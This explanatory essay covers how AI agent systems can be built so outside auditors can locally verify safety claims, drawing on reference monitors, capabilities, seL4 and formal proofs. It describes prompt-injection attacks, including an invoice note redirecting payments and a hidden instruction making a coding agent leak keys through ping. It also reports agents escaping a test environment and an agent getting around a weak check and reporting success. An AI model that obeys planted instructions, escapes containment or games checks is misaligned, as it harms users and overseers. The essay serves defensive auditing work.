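# Designing AI systems so that outside auditors can check safety claims locally

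## What it means to check a safety claim locally

A safety claim is a statement that a system will not do some specified harmful thing under stated conditions. AI developers make such claims about their products, and an outside auditor, who is independent of the developer, may want to check them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for how such audits should work, distinguishes verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or characterises a system more broadly. A local check is a kind of verification that needs only a small, identified part of the system and stated assumptions about the rest. Engineers have long arranged ordinary software so that outsiders can check some claims this way. It is an open question how far this is possible for a system with a large neural network at its centre, and the answer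 depends heavily on the claim.

### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can call tools such as email, a shell or a bank interface. It reads each incoming invoice, works out whom to pay and how much, and requests a payment. The agent does not have the bank password, so its request goes to a payment gate, an ordinary program of perhaps two hundred lines that has the password. The gate forwards requests for $1,000 or less to the bank. For larger amounts, it checks for an employee's digital signature on that exact payee and amount, and refuses the payment if there is none.

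The developer makes two claims about this system.

- The payment claim: no payment above $1,000 leaves without a human signature.
- The honesty claim: the agent will not try to mislead its operator.

An auditor can check the payment claim by reading the gate and mostly ignoring the model. The model may misread an invoice or be misled by prompt injection, which is text that an attacker plants in data the agent reads to make the agent follow the attacker's instructions. For example, a note on an invoice might say that the supplier's bank details have changed and that the finance director has already approved the transfer. Even if the model accepts this and requests $50,000 for the attacker, the gate blocks the payment because no employee has signed.

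The honesty claim has no single gate that an auditor could check, because any sentence the agent writes to its operator could be misleading, and the whole model is involved in producing every sentence.

Where a rule sits affects how much an auditor has to check. In *GreyZone*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried an attack much like the one above on an open-source banking assistant, with the malicious text in an invoice note. Four automated attack tools made three attempts each, and none produced a payment to the attacker. In one run, though, the assistant chose the attacker as payee, selected a payment method, and stopped only to ask the user for confirmation. It asked because its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer writes for a model, told it to. To rely on that confirmation step, an auditor has to believe that the model will obey the instruction whatever an invoice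 contains, which is a claim about the whole model. If the rule were inside the gate instead, the auditor would only have to check two hundred lines of code.

### Three tests of locality

A system can be divided into a small part, K, and everything else, R. The specification, P, states precisely what the system must or must not do. A local check establishes that K and R together satisfy P for every R that meets some stated assumptions, A. The auditor has to understand K and confirm that R meets A, but R can otherwise be anything. Three tests show how local a given check is.

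To check the payment claim, the auditor needs to read only the gate's code and the settings that determine who holds the bank password and the signing keys. A competent reader could finish in a day or two.

*What must the auditor assume about the rest?* Here the auditor must assume that only the gate can reach the bank, that the agent cannot alter the gate or get an employee's signing key, and that the underlying operating system and hardware work properly. The hardware and software that must work correctly for a claim to hold are its trusted computing base; everything else may misbehave without breaking the claim. "Trusted" means only that the claim depends on these parts, whether or not they deserve trust. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) gives a real example. It presents a machine-checked proof that a small software framework for agents keeps to a stated policy whatever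 action the model requests. It then lists what a user must still trust, including the policy itself, the proof tool and the assumption that every outside effect passes through the checked interface. The list does not include the model, its prompts or its training.

Two hundred lines therefore understates how much code the auditor relies on, because the payment gate runs on an operating system with millions of lines that the auditor won't read. Moon and Varshney point to a recently disclosed flaw in the Linux kernel that had been there for nearly a decade. Many other people depend on the same kernel and look for its faults, which is a decent reason for the auditor not to read it, but that reason should be listed among the written assumptions.

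A local check survives changes elsewhere in the system unless they break one of its assumptions. The payment check still holds if the developer swaps in a new model, but it fails if the developer gives the agent a web browser with a saved login to the bank. The auditor can then identify the assumption that failed, which is that the gate is the only route to the bank. This matters because AI products change constantly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, and they want findings to state the conditions under which they are valid and to lapse when those conditions fail. The assumptions behind a local check serve as these conditions.

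Some checks are more local than others. A rule that the agent may pay only approved suppliers depends on the gate, the list of suppliers, and anyone who can edit the list, including an agent that can persuade a clerk to add a name. Checking this rule is still fairly local, but less so than checking the signature rule.

The honesty claim does badly on all three tests. The auditor would have to understand the entire model, which leaves little to make assumptions about, and would have to check the claim again after any retraining. Nobody could settle a claim of this kind by reading one component, as Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) illustrates. In it, the company, which makes the Claude models, assesses the danger from misalignment, roughly a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend. The argument depends on eight main claims, which cover the models' hidden abilities, known and unknown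 forms of misalignment, the chance that safeguards catch harmful behaviour, and whether the list of threats is itself sufficient. Supporting evidence comes from experience with earlier models, from the training process and from tests. The conclusions are worded as "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely", and the stated limitations include the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

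### Why handing over the model does not help much

An auditor who is given a language model can't check a safety claim by examining its weights one at a time. The model is a very large mathematical function, and its weights are the billions of numbers that determine what the function does. To produce each word, a computer turns the text so far into numbers, combines them with the weights in layer after layer, and calculates a probability for every possible next word. Training starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them so that the outputs score better. Engineers don't choose individual weights or assign them functions. A model's tendency to be honest or deceptive depends on how an enormous number of weights act together on a particular text, and many of the same weights also help with grammar and arithmetic.

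Unlike a model's weights, the gate has source code that shows what the programmer intended. One line tells it to refuse if the amount exceeds the limit and the signature is missing, and the auditor can compare that line with the specification. For weights, the closest equivalent is the training data and the scoring rule. These record what the developer rewarded, but the model may have learned something else from those rewards.

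Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) write in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that the model has become a central part of the trusted computing base in many agent systems, although its behaviour is probabilistic and nobody can fully interpret it. Training a model never to do something gives only a statistical assurance, which varies with the inputs. If a model enforces the signature rule 99% of the time and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends a hundred invoices has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Real attackers also learn from their attempts and can search for inputs that work.

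A model's internals can still be useful to an auditor. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small networks to detect lies told by four open language models. They found that accurate detection depended crucially on access to a hidden layer, the intermediate numbers a model computes before it answers. The detectors still made errors, and deeper access did not always improve them on kinds of lie that were absent from their training data. They provide useful evidence about a model's honesty, but this falls well short of being able to read the model as one reads a gate.

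The other main instrument is end-to-end evaluation, which tests the complete system's behaviour on chosen inputs without relying on knowledge of its parts. Its weakness is that it tests only those inputs. Zhou and colleagues note that when an attack tool fails, it has failed to demonstrate one attack under the tested conditions, and the agent may still be insecure. For example, twelve clean runs, even if fully independent, would be compatible at 95% confidence with a failure rate as high as 22%.

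### The outsider's position

A developer's own engineers can cope with scattered evidence because they have months to work through it and colleagues to ask. Outsiders find this much harder. When OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, the only external investigation was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the investigators had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report.

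Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had no more access than the public. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes a minimum level of access for outside evaluators, with limited information about the model and at least twenty business days to query it. The paper acknowledges that evaluators with this level of access will probably find only the obvious vulnerabilities.

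Deeper access helps the auditor more than it helps the auditor's readers. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, using only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing. METR had far more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers have to trust METR about much of the evidence behind them.

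Local checks ease this problem. A developer that guards its weights as trade secrets loses little by showing someone a payment gate, and a sceptic who distrusts the first auditor can read the same two hundred lines of code. The developer must still reveal what else can reach the bank, which may be more sensitive than the gate.

### Four questions for the auditor

A local check can go wrong even when the auditor reads every line correctly. Any such check has to answer four questions:

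1. Is the rule right?
2. Is it enforced?
3. Can it be bypassed?
4. Is this the system in use?

An attacker can get around the payment rule by sending six invoices for $900 each. Every payment satisfies the specification, and the company still loses $5,400. Careful coding can't fix a rule that forbids the wrong thing, and the right rule for an agent can be hard to find. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that a phone app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can write permissions in advance, whereas an agent takes on whatever its user types.

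Enforcement depends on whether the code does what the rule requires. Suppose the gate confirms that a signature is present but never checks that it matches the payee and the amount. The agent could then reuse last week's signature for today's payment. Someone reading the code carefully would probably catch this error. Formal verification, in which a machine checks a proof that a mathematical model of the system meets its specification, could rule it out.

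Even a perfect gate does little good if an agent can get around it, for example through the browser with the saved bank login. Security engineers use the term "reference monitor" for a component that checks every access and can't be bypassed or tampered with. Building one for an agent is harder than it sounds, because an agent that works a browser through clicks and keystrokes never issues anything labelled "payment". At that level, it isn't obvious which actions a rule about payments should apply to.

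Finally, the company may show the auditor one version of the gate and run another. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and Marino, 2025) proposes running safety tests inside isolated hardware that signs the results, so that users can later verify that they are interacting with the model that passed. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) applies a similar idea to guardrails, the filters that restrict an agent's tool calls or replies. The user gets cryptographic proof that the guardrail ran, while the developer keeps the rest of the agent private. This proof doesn't show that the guardrail's rules are good, and the paper firmly warns against advertising it as proof of safety.

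### Where researchers disagree

The payment gate is an easy case, and researchers differ over how to check harder ones. Some would verify the ordinary software around the model and assume nothing about how the model behaves, as Moon and Varshney do. Others would require the model to supply a proof with each output, which a small independent program could check without relying on the model. A more mathematical group treats the trained network as a function and tries to prove limits on its outputs across whole ranges of inputs. Others would change the network and build it from parts that an auditor can inspect separately. Still others would rely mainly on testing the complete system. Their position draws support from Brundage and colleagues, who warn that an auditor who examines one component in isolation can misjudge the risk of the whole system.

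## How computer security made some claims checkable by outsiders

By 1970 the US Air Force wanted to process classified information on computers that people without security clearance could also use. It needed to know that no uncleared user's program could read a classified file. Nobody could establish this by reading the operating system's code, because it was long and a mistake almost anywhere in it might expose the file.

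Computer scientists have since found ways to settle claims like this by examining much less code. Current proposals for AI systems use three of them: the reference monitor, the capability and the machine-checked proof.

### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the Air Force, introduced the idea of putting every access decision in one component, the reference monitor. When a program tries to open a file, the hardware suspends the program and passes control to the monitor. The monitor checks who is running the program and how secret the file is against the policy, then either opens the file or blocks access. The monitor must be impossible to bypass or alter, and small enough for someone to analyse and test completely.

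The monitor has to be small so that an auditor can check it. A monitor with a million lines of code might enforce the policy perfectly, but no outsider could confirm it. For example, Microsoft designed Windows NT to contain a reference monitor, and it is unclear whether anyone independent has ever verified that programs can't bypass or tamper with it.

Three years after Anderson, Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out eight principles for designing secure systems. Most of them also make a system easier to audit, and the payment gate from the invoice example follows several:

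- Economy of mechanism: the gate is short. As *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* explains, a simpler design is easier to test and validate.
- Fail-safe defaults: the gate refuses any large payment that lacks a signature, so a case the programmer forgot about should end in a refusal.
- Complete mediation: the gate checks every payment.
- Least privilege: the agent has no bank password, because it doesn't need one.
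- Separation of privilege: a large payment needs both the agent's request and an employee's signature.

Outsiders gain most from another of the eight principles, open design, which says that protection should not depend on attackers not knowing how it works. If the gate were secure only while its code stayed secret, showing the code to an auditor would be risky for the developer, and letting the auditor publish it would be riskier. With an open design, only the passwords and keys have to stay secret.

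In 1983 the US Department of Defense turned these ideas into a standard for grading computer systems, usually known as the Orange Book. Grades ran from D up to A1. To reach B3, the second-highest grade, a vendor had to implement a reference monitor and exclude from the trusted computing base any code that wasn't essential to enforcing the security policy. A1 also required formal methods of design and verification. A vendor could therefore improve its grade by shrinking the part that evaluators had to examine, even if the rest of the product had as many bugs as before. The Department cancelled the Orange Book in 2002, after an international standard had replaced it.

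### Capabilities

Most operating systems decide what a program may access based on whose account it runs under. Miller and Shapiro use the card game Solitaire to show the problem in *Paradigm Regained*. The game needs to draw in its window, receive clicks and perhaps save a file, but it runs with all of its user's rights. It could search the user's email for information to sell, and the operating system would still be working as specified.

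Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn described an alternative in 1966. In their design, a program acts only through capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference to an object together with the right to use it. A program that doesn't hold a capability for a file can't even request that file.

Miller and Shapiro illustrate the difference with two Unix commands that both copy a file:

```
cp foo.txt bar.txt
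cat < foo.txt > bar.txt
```

The first command gives the program `cp` two names. `cp` has to open the files itself, so it needs the right to open any file that the user might name. In the second command, the user's shell opens both files and gives `cat` the two open files, which are all it needs. (On an ordinary Unix system `cat` still has the rest of the user's rights, but it could do this job without them.)

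The object-capability model applies the same idea inside a program. Code can affect something only by sending a message to an object it holds a reference to. Under the rule Miller and Shapiro sum up as "only connectivity begets connectivity", code can get a reference by starting with one, creating the object, or receiving the reference in a message.

Suppose that the company with the payment gate buys a 50,000-line program, `InvoiceReader`, to process its invoices. The code that starts everything up might look like this:

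```
start(system):
    bank   = system.connect("bank", password)
    inbox  = system.open_mailbox("invoices", READ_ONLY)
    gate   = new PaymentGate(bank, staff_keys)
    reader = new InvoiceReader(inbox, gate)
    reader.run()
```

An auditor who has not read `InvoiceReader` can still work out the worst it could do. It receives references to the inbox and the gate. It can create new objects, but those start with only the references it passes to them. The gate keeps its reference to the bank private and offers only one operation, requesting a payment. At worst, then, `InvoiceReader` can read all the invoices and make any payment the gate allows. To conclude this, the auditor reads the six lines above, the gate and the mailbox code.

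Most popular languages don't permit this reasoning, because they let any code open a file or a network connection by name. In such a language, `InvoiceReader` could contain these two lines:

```
key = open_file("/secrets/bank_password").read()
connect("bank", key).pay("Attacker Ltd", 50000)
```

The start-up code looks as safe as before. The two lines could be anywhere in the 50,000, or in a library that `InvoiceReader` uses, so the auditor would have to read everything. Security researchers call this kind of power ambient authority, because code has it by virtue of where it runs, without being handed a reference.

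Even in a capability language, an auditor needs more than a map of which objects hold references to which others. The reader holds a reference to the gate and the gate holds one to the bank, so the map suggests that the reader might be able to reach the bank. Devriese, Birkedal and Piessens point out in *Reasoning about Object Capabilities with Logical Relations and Effect Parametricity* that such maps give only a conservative bound, because they ignore how the objects behave. The gate's code rules out an unsigned $50,000 payment, so the auditor has to read that code as well.

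Devriese and colleagues prove that this combined reasoning is sound for a simplified version of JavaScript. Their theorem concerns properties of a program's effects, such as making no unsigned payment above $1,000. If everything a piece of untrusted code can use has such a property, the code has it too, whatever it contains. The theorem covers only properties that an outsider could in principle enforce by choosing the code's references. For example, the property must allow the code to do nothing, and to do one acceptable thing after another. A gate that judges each payment separately can therefore still let the six $900 invoices through, although a gate that keeps a running total could stop them. No choice of references can force the code to return the right answer, so `InvoiceReader` may still misread an invoice.

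### What reviewers found with Joe-E

In *Joe-E*, Mettler, Wagner and Close started with Java, which many programmers already knew, and removed the features that break this kind of reasoning. Every Joe-E program is an ordinary Java program that also passes an automatic checker.

The simplest example is a log whose dozen lines of code keep the entries in a private field and offer one operation, which adds text to the end. In Java, a reviewer can't conclude from those lines alone that no other code can change or delete an entry. One Java feature lets other code switch off the protection on private fields, and another lets programmers add routines that ignore Java's safety rules. To be sure about the log, the reviewer would have to read the whole application. Joe-E, a restricted version of Java, forbids both features, so reading the log's own code is enough.

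Joe-E closes some leaks that are hard to spot. Suppose component A calls component B, which holds a secret capability and passes it to a helper. If the helper fails, it can put the capability inside an error message, and Java delivers the message to A unless B intercepts it. A then has the capability, and nothing in B's code shows how. Joe-E prevents this by requiring error messages to contain only unchangeable data.

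The checker examines one file at a time, so its results for the old files remain valid when someone adds a new one. A reviewer's conclusions about the log remain valid in the same way.

The main test was Waterken, a web server that runs applications whose owners don't trust each other. It has about 13,000 lines of Joe-E and 4,000 lines of unrestricted Java. Mettler and colleagues say that during a security review of the server, following the references let reviewers concentrate on a small fraction of the code at a time. In one place, the server's storage code would have been safe only if all the code that called it behaved well. The developers had the Joe-E checker enforce this, so reviewers no longer had to read the calling code. These results are encouraging, but they come from the people who built the language, who don't count the bugs that reviewers found or compare the effort with a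 review of ordinary Java.

The approach depends on someone going through the standard library and deciding which operations are safe to allow, which is hard to get right. In Java, for instance, a reference to a file comes with an operation that returns the folder containing it. By repeating that operation, a program with access to one file could climb to the top of the disk and reach everything, so Joe-E leaves the operation out. An earlier review of DarpaBrowser, a web browser that relied on the older capability language E, found that E's list of approved operations included a number that broke the rules. Mettler and colleagues say they may have made similar mistakes, and call this a substantial weakness.

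### Machine-checked proof and seL4

Even careful reviewers miss mistakes, but formal verification can rule out whole classes of them because its machine-checked proof covers every possible run of the program.

The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. It has about 10,000 lines of code and decides every access through capabilities. Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, who uses it to confine AI agents, summarises what its proofs establish:

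- The kernel's C code implements its specification, so it can do only what the specification allows.
- Integrity: a component can change only what its capabilities give it authority over.
- Confidentiality: a component can learn only what its capabilities let it read.

The proofs hold for particular configurations of seL4 on particular hardware. They assume that the hardware works and the system started up correctly. They don't cover timing channels, in which one program learns another's secrets by measuring how long operations take. An auditor has to decide whether these assumptions hold for the machine, but doesn't have to look for mistakes in the C code.

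According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), this assurance took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for seL4's 8,700 lines of C, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code. Few other projects could commit that much labor.

### Proof-carrying code

Finding a proof can take years, but checking one is quick and mechanical. In 1997 George Necula used this difference to let people safely run programs from strangers, a method he called proof-carrying code. It works as follows:

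1. The recipient publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that programs may not read memory outside the area assigned to them.
2. The producer writes a program and a proof that the program obeys the policy, and sends both.
3. The recipient's software goes through the program and works out a logical statement that, if true, guarantees that the program obeys the policy.
4. A small checker confirms that the proof establishes exactly that statement. If it does, the recipient runs the program.

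Suppose the program looks up entry *i* in a table with ten entries, numbered 0 to 9. The statement to be proved will include the condition that *i* is between 0 and 9 whenever the program reaches that instruction. The producer's proof might rely on an earlier line that stops the program if *i* is out of range. Loops make proofs harder to find, because the producer has to find a fact that stays true on every pass. The checker only has to confirm that each step of the proof follows from earlier ones by an accepted rule.

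The proof is a certificate, meaning evidence shipped with the program that a small independent checker can verify. The auditor doesn't have to trust the producer or the producer's tools. If someone alters the program in transit, the statement that the proof must establish usually changes, and the proof fails the check. If the proof still passes, the altered program also obeys the policy.

An unreliable author, such as a language model, can therefore write the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if a model produces nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and make the model try again. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024) divide the work similarly in AGORA, a service for verifying compiled programs. Anyone can submit assertions about a program, and only the software that validates them belongs to the trusted computing base. Some researchers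 now want AI systems to attach proofs to their own outputs.

### How AI has changed the cost

In 2026 AI made proofs of this kind much less work. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to verify xv6, an operating system kernel with 6,657 lines of code. The work took 102 days, including the time to build the method, and uncovered 11 bugs in xv6. They proved, for example, that if a user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only `hello world` or one of a few listed errors in response.

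The comparison with seL4's 20 person-years is not quite fair, because the xv6 proof doesn't cover confidentiality. It also doesn't guarantee that the system will print anything. The proof is far longer than seL4's, at about 1.6 million lines, or 240 for each line of the kernel. Its length matters little to an auditor, who can leave the proof to the checker and read the theorem and its assumptions. The assumptions do need attention, because Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the standard mathematical model of the processor, which is part of their trusted computing base. If they had missed it, they could have produced a valid proof about a machine slightly different from the real one.

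The largest project so far is a collaboration between Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The libraries came from Google's OSS-Fuzz project (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). OSS-Fuzz uses small test programs that feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any causes a crash. Claude set out to prove that no possible input would cause one.

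The proofs have precise limits, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out:

- They cover 239 test programs. If a library has a function that none of these programs uses, the proofs don't apply to it.
- They show that a program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A library that calculates the wrong answer can still pass.
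- They apply to inputs under 64 megabytes.
- They apply to single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V processors, with a fixed amount of memory and a mathematical model standing in for Linux. Most phones and servers use other kinds of processor, so they run different compiled code.

Claude also patched bugs, and a proof about a patched library doesn't cover older copies still in use. Claude failed on some test programs. Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those programs, the parts of the system that users have to trust, and the proofs that needed no code changes, and has invited others to verify the work. Outsiders don't have to trust Claude to do so, because the small, established core of the proof tool Rocq checked every proof.

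Ordinary companies can now afford to verify code with formal proofs. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) estimates that AI-written proofs cost a few dollars per line of code on average, though this varies a lot. At that rate, verifying a 200-line payment gate might cost around $1,000. It could cost more, because a payment gate may lack the unusually exact specifications that cryptographic code starts with.

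Even when proofs are easy to produce, an auditor still has to read the specification. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used AI agents to prove that the code behind the messaging app Signal has key security properties. The 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model, and human judgement is the only check on those lines. Errors there can be serious. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), AI agents wrote security software along with proofs that it was correct, but some defects survived. One routine for deriving encryption keys had values in the wrong order, yet it passed every proof that the specification required. An agent also got around a weak check and reported success.

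Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to writing specifications and choosing the right model and assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the misordered keys are evidence for it.

### What made these claims checkable

All of these successes began with a claim that was easy to state, such as "nobody can change or delete a log entry" or "the program does not crash." Someone who has never seen the code can judge whether such a claim is the right thing to ask for. This gets harder as the specification grows, and judging Signal's 26,000 lines already requires specialists.

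The rules of the language or the processor also fix what each instruction does in a given situation, which is the kind of determinism that matters for a proof. Events can still happen in a different order each time, because xv6 runs on several processor cores at once. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to cover every possible order, and they could do so because their model of the hardware defines which orders are possible.

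Finally, the part the auditor didn't read could affect the rest of the system only through a narrow interface. Mettler and colleagues describe an image viewer that downloads decoders for new file formats. The viewer gives a decoder some bytes and gets back a grid of colours, and Joe-E prevents the decoder from accessing anything else. A malicious decoder could waste processor time or memory, but otherwise the worst it could do is return the wrong picture. An auditor can establish all of this without reading the decoder, but would have to examine it to find out whether the picture is right.

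## The case for verifying the software around the model

Many security researchers would treat the language model in an agent the way Joe-E treats an image decoder whose code the auditor hasn't read. They would assume that the model may request anything, and try to prove that the software around it lets only permitted actions through.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, argues that an agent system shouldn't rely on its model to behave well, just as an operating system doesn't rely on the programs it runs to behave well. Training a model to resist attacks helps, but attackers have kept finding ways past trained defences, first in image classifiers and later in language models.

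*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) gives a structural reason for this. A model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of an invoice as a single stream. The markers that separate them are also text, so an attacker can imitate them. Nothing in the stream proves where a sentence came from, so the model has to judge by content that the attacker may have written. Databases once had a similar weakness because they received commands and customers' data in the same string, and engineers fixed it by sending the two separately.

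Bhattarai and Vu state as a theorem that attackers have a nonzero chance of fooling any separator learned from content. They only sketch the proof, and the chance might be tiny, so the theorem doesn't show that a well-trained model is dangerous in practice. It does suggest why a developer can't give an auditor a guarantee based on training alone.

### A model that can request anything

Moon and Varshney call their version of this approach containment verification. They compare it to a nuclear reactor's control rods, which drop under gravity when active control fails, whatever the cause.

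They write the software around the model in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that checks code against a specification. The model appears in the code as a procedure with no body. The verifier knows only that it returns a value of the type `Action`, so it has to prove the policy for every possible value. For the invoice agent, the type might look like this:

```
Action = ReadInvoice(id)
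       | RequestPayment(payee, amount, signature)
       | Stop
```

The agent has no action for requesting a web page, but it can request a $50,000 payment with a forged signature, so the proof has to cover that request.

The proof relates two descriptions of the software. One, M, is a short, abstract account of what the software may do. The other, I, describes in more detail how the program works. In both, a step begins in a state *s*. The model supplies an action *a*, the software emits an event *e*, and the state becomes *s′*. The event represents the step's effect on the outside world, such as a payment, or no effect if the software refuses the request. A policy, Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s′*), determines whether the step is acceptable. For the payment gate, Π would rule out any step in which *e* is a payment above $1,000 and *a* has no valid signature.

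The theorem has two conditions, and Dafny checks both:

1. M is safe. Each of its steps satisfies the policy, whatever sequence of actions the model supplies.
2. I refines M. They start in matching states. Whenever they are in matching states and I takes a step, M can take a step on the same action that emits a matching event and ends in a matching state. If M's step satisfies the policy, so does I's.

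Every step of I therefore satisfies the policy, whichever model supplies the actions. Any run of I starts in a state that matches M's, so M can copy the first step. The two are then in matching states again, so M can copy the second step, and so on. This gives M a run with exactly the same actions. The first condition makes M's run safe, and the second condition then makes I's run safe too.

The guarantee doesn't weaken as models improve, because the proof covers every sequence of actions a model could produce. Even a brilliant model that spends months planning a theft can only produce one of those sequences.

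Bhattarai and Vu have a simpler theorem of the same kind. If a deterministic checker works correctly and sees every action, then nothing the model writes can cause an action that the checker denies. This is nearly true by definition, and the hard part is showing that the checker does work correctly and see every action. Moon and Varshney go further and prove that the checking is correct for a particular program.

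### From the theorem to a running agent

The theorem covers events in a description of the software. It applies to a running agent only if every outside effect passes through the verified interface as an event, an assumption Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity.

This assumption can fail in ways that are easy to miss. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but not before `ping`, which tests the connection to another computer. Because `ping` first looks up that computer's name, an instruction hidden in a code file could make the agent leak secret keys by putting them in the name. A proof about the approval rule would have helped only if its author had realised that `ping` can send data.

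The auditor also has to trust the code that turns the model's text into an `Action`, the definitions of which states and events match, and the compiler that translates Dafny into the Python program that runs. The proof doesn't cover timing or the effects of several programs running at once, because the description leaves them out.

Moon and Varshney tried the method on PocketFlow, a framework of about a hundred lines for building agents. The verified version accepts four types of action and enforces three rules. The agent may read files only inside a given folder, may call only tools on an approved list, and must stop after a fixed number of steps. Language models wrote the specifications and proofs for two workflows, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents to answer questions. Each workflow had two runs. In one, the model that wrote the safety rules couldn't see the code, so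 it couldn't just restate what the code did. Without that restriction, one rule passed only because it had nothing to apply to. Dafny accepted every final proof, in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path through a workflow.

An auditor can easily repeat checks this fast, but PocketFlow is a very small case. Moon and Varshney have not yet shown that the method works for frameworks with dozens of action types.

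Even rules this simple need careful reading. In the theorem, the folder rule requires each recorded file path to start with the folder's name. If this only compares text, the path `/work/../secrets.txt` satisfies the rule even though the two dots lead out of the folder. An auditor would have to check that other code resolves the path first.

The strength of the guarantee also depends on how narrow the interface is. If the agent is permitted to run arbitrary shell commands, the proof establishes almost nothing about what it can do.

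### What gets past a correct gate

Alhindi measured how much protection an agent gets when software perfectly enforces a list of permitted functions but doesn't judge how the agent uses them. The experiment used AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an agent tasks such as paying a bill in a simulated world, and plants an attacker's instructions in the data that the agent's tools return. It scores whether the agent finishes the task and whether the attack succeeds.

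Alhindi ran the agent on seL4, the microkernel with machine-checked proofs, and required a separate capability for each function. In one setup the agent held a capability for every function, and in the other only for those its current task needed. Both setups gave the model the same list of functions, so only the capabilities differed.

Alhindi ran each of 249 attack cases three times. Attacks succeeded in 48% of runs when the agent held every capability and in 7% when it held only the necessary ones. In the restricted setup, the model tried 2,095 times to call functions it had no capability for, and the kernel blocked every attempt.

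In those runs, though, an attack could fail because the model bungled or ignored it. To rule this out, Alhindi replaced the model with a script that performs the user's task and then makes every call the attacker wants. When the script had every capability, it succeeded in 248 of the 249 cases. When it had only the restricted set, the kernel blocked 181 of those 248 attacks (73%), and 67 got through.

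The second test is the relevant one for an auditor who wants to assume nothing about the model. The agent in the first test was gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a more capable model that an attacker had fooled might do better than 7%. In both tests, the kernel guarantees that the agent can use only the functions it holds, but the amount of harm the agent does with them differs.

Every successful attack used only functions that the task needed. About half of the successful attacks on the restricted model used `send_money`, which the agent had so that it could pay a bill, and named the attacker as the recipient. This was possible because a capability for `send_money` doesn't restrict whom the agent pays.

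The restrictions may also have made the agent less useful. Without an attack, it completed 58% of tasks with the restricted set and 68% with every function. Under attack, it completed 43% and 46%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the first comparison used only 37 tasks, so the restrictions could still have lowered the completion rate by ten percentage points.

The results probably overstate how well the method works, because Alhindi took each task's permissions from AgentDojo's reference solution. A company that has to set permissions before it knows the task would grant more, and more attacks would get through. seL4's proofs also don't cover the prototype's configuration. It was a debug build on an emulated processor, and nobody has finished verifying the tool that sets up its compartments. The experiment therefore tests the design, but an auditor couldn't rely on seL4's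 proofs for this system.

### Tracking where a value came from

To stop the misuse of `send_money`, the gate needs a record of where the recipient's account number came from. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps this record. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works and extends it.

CaMeL uses two language models. The planner sees the user's request but none of the data that the agent will read, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. For the request "pay the latest invoice", the program might be:

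```
invoice = read_invoice("latest")
payee   = ask_reader("Which account gets the money?", invoice)
amount  = ask_reader("What is the total?", invoice)
request_payment(payee, amount)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When it reaches `ask_reader`, it passes the invoice to the second model, the quarantined reader. The reader has no tools and can only return a value.

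Suppose an attacker puts a note on the invoice instructing the agent to email the customer list to a stranger. The note can't add that step, because the planner finished the program before the agent opened the invoice. But it can still cause the reader to return the attacker's account number as `payee`.

CaMeL's interpreter tags every value with where it came from and who may see it, and anything calculated from that value inherits the tag. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a short policy on the tags. A policy for payments might refuse any payee that came from an invoice rather than from the user. Security researchers call this kind of labelling information-flow control.

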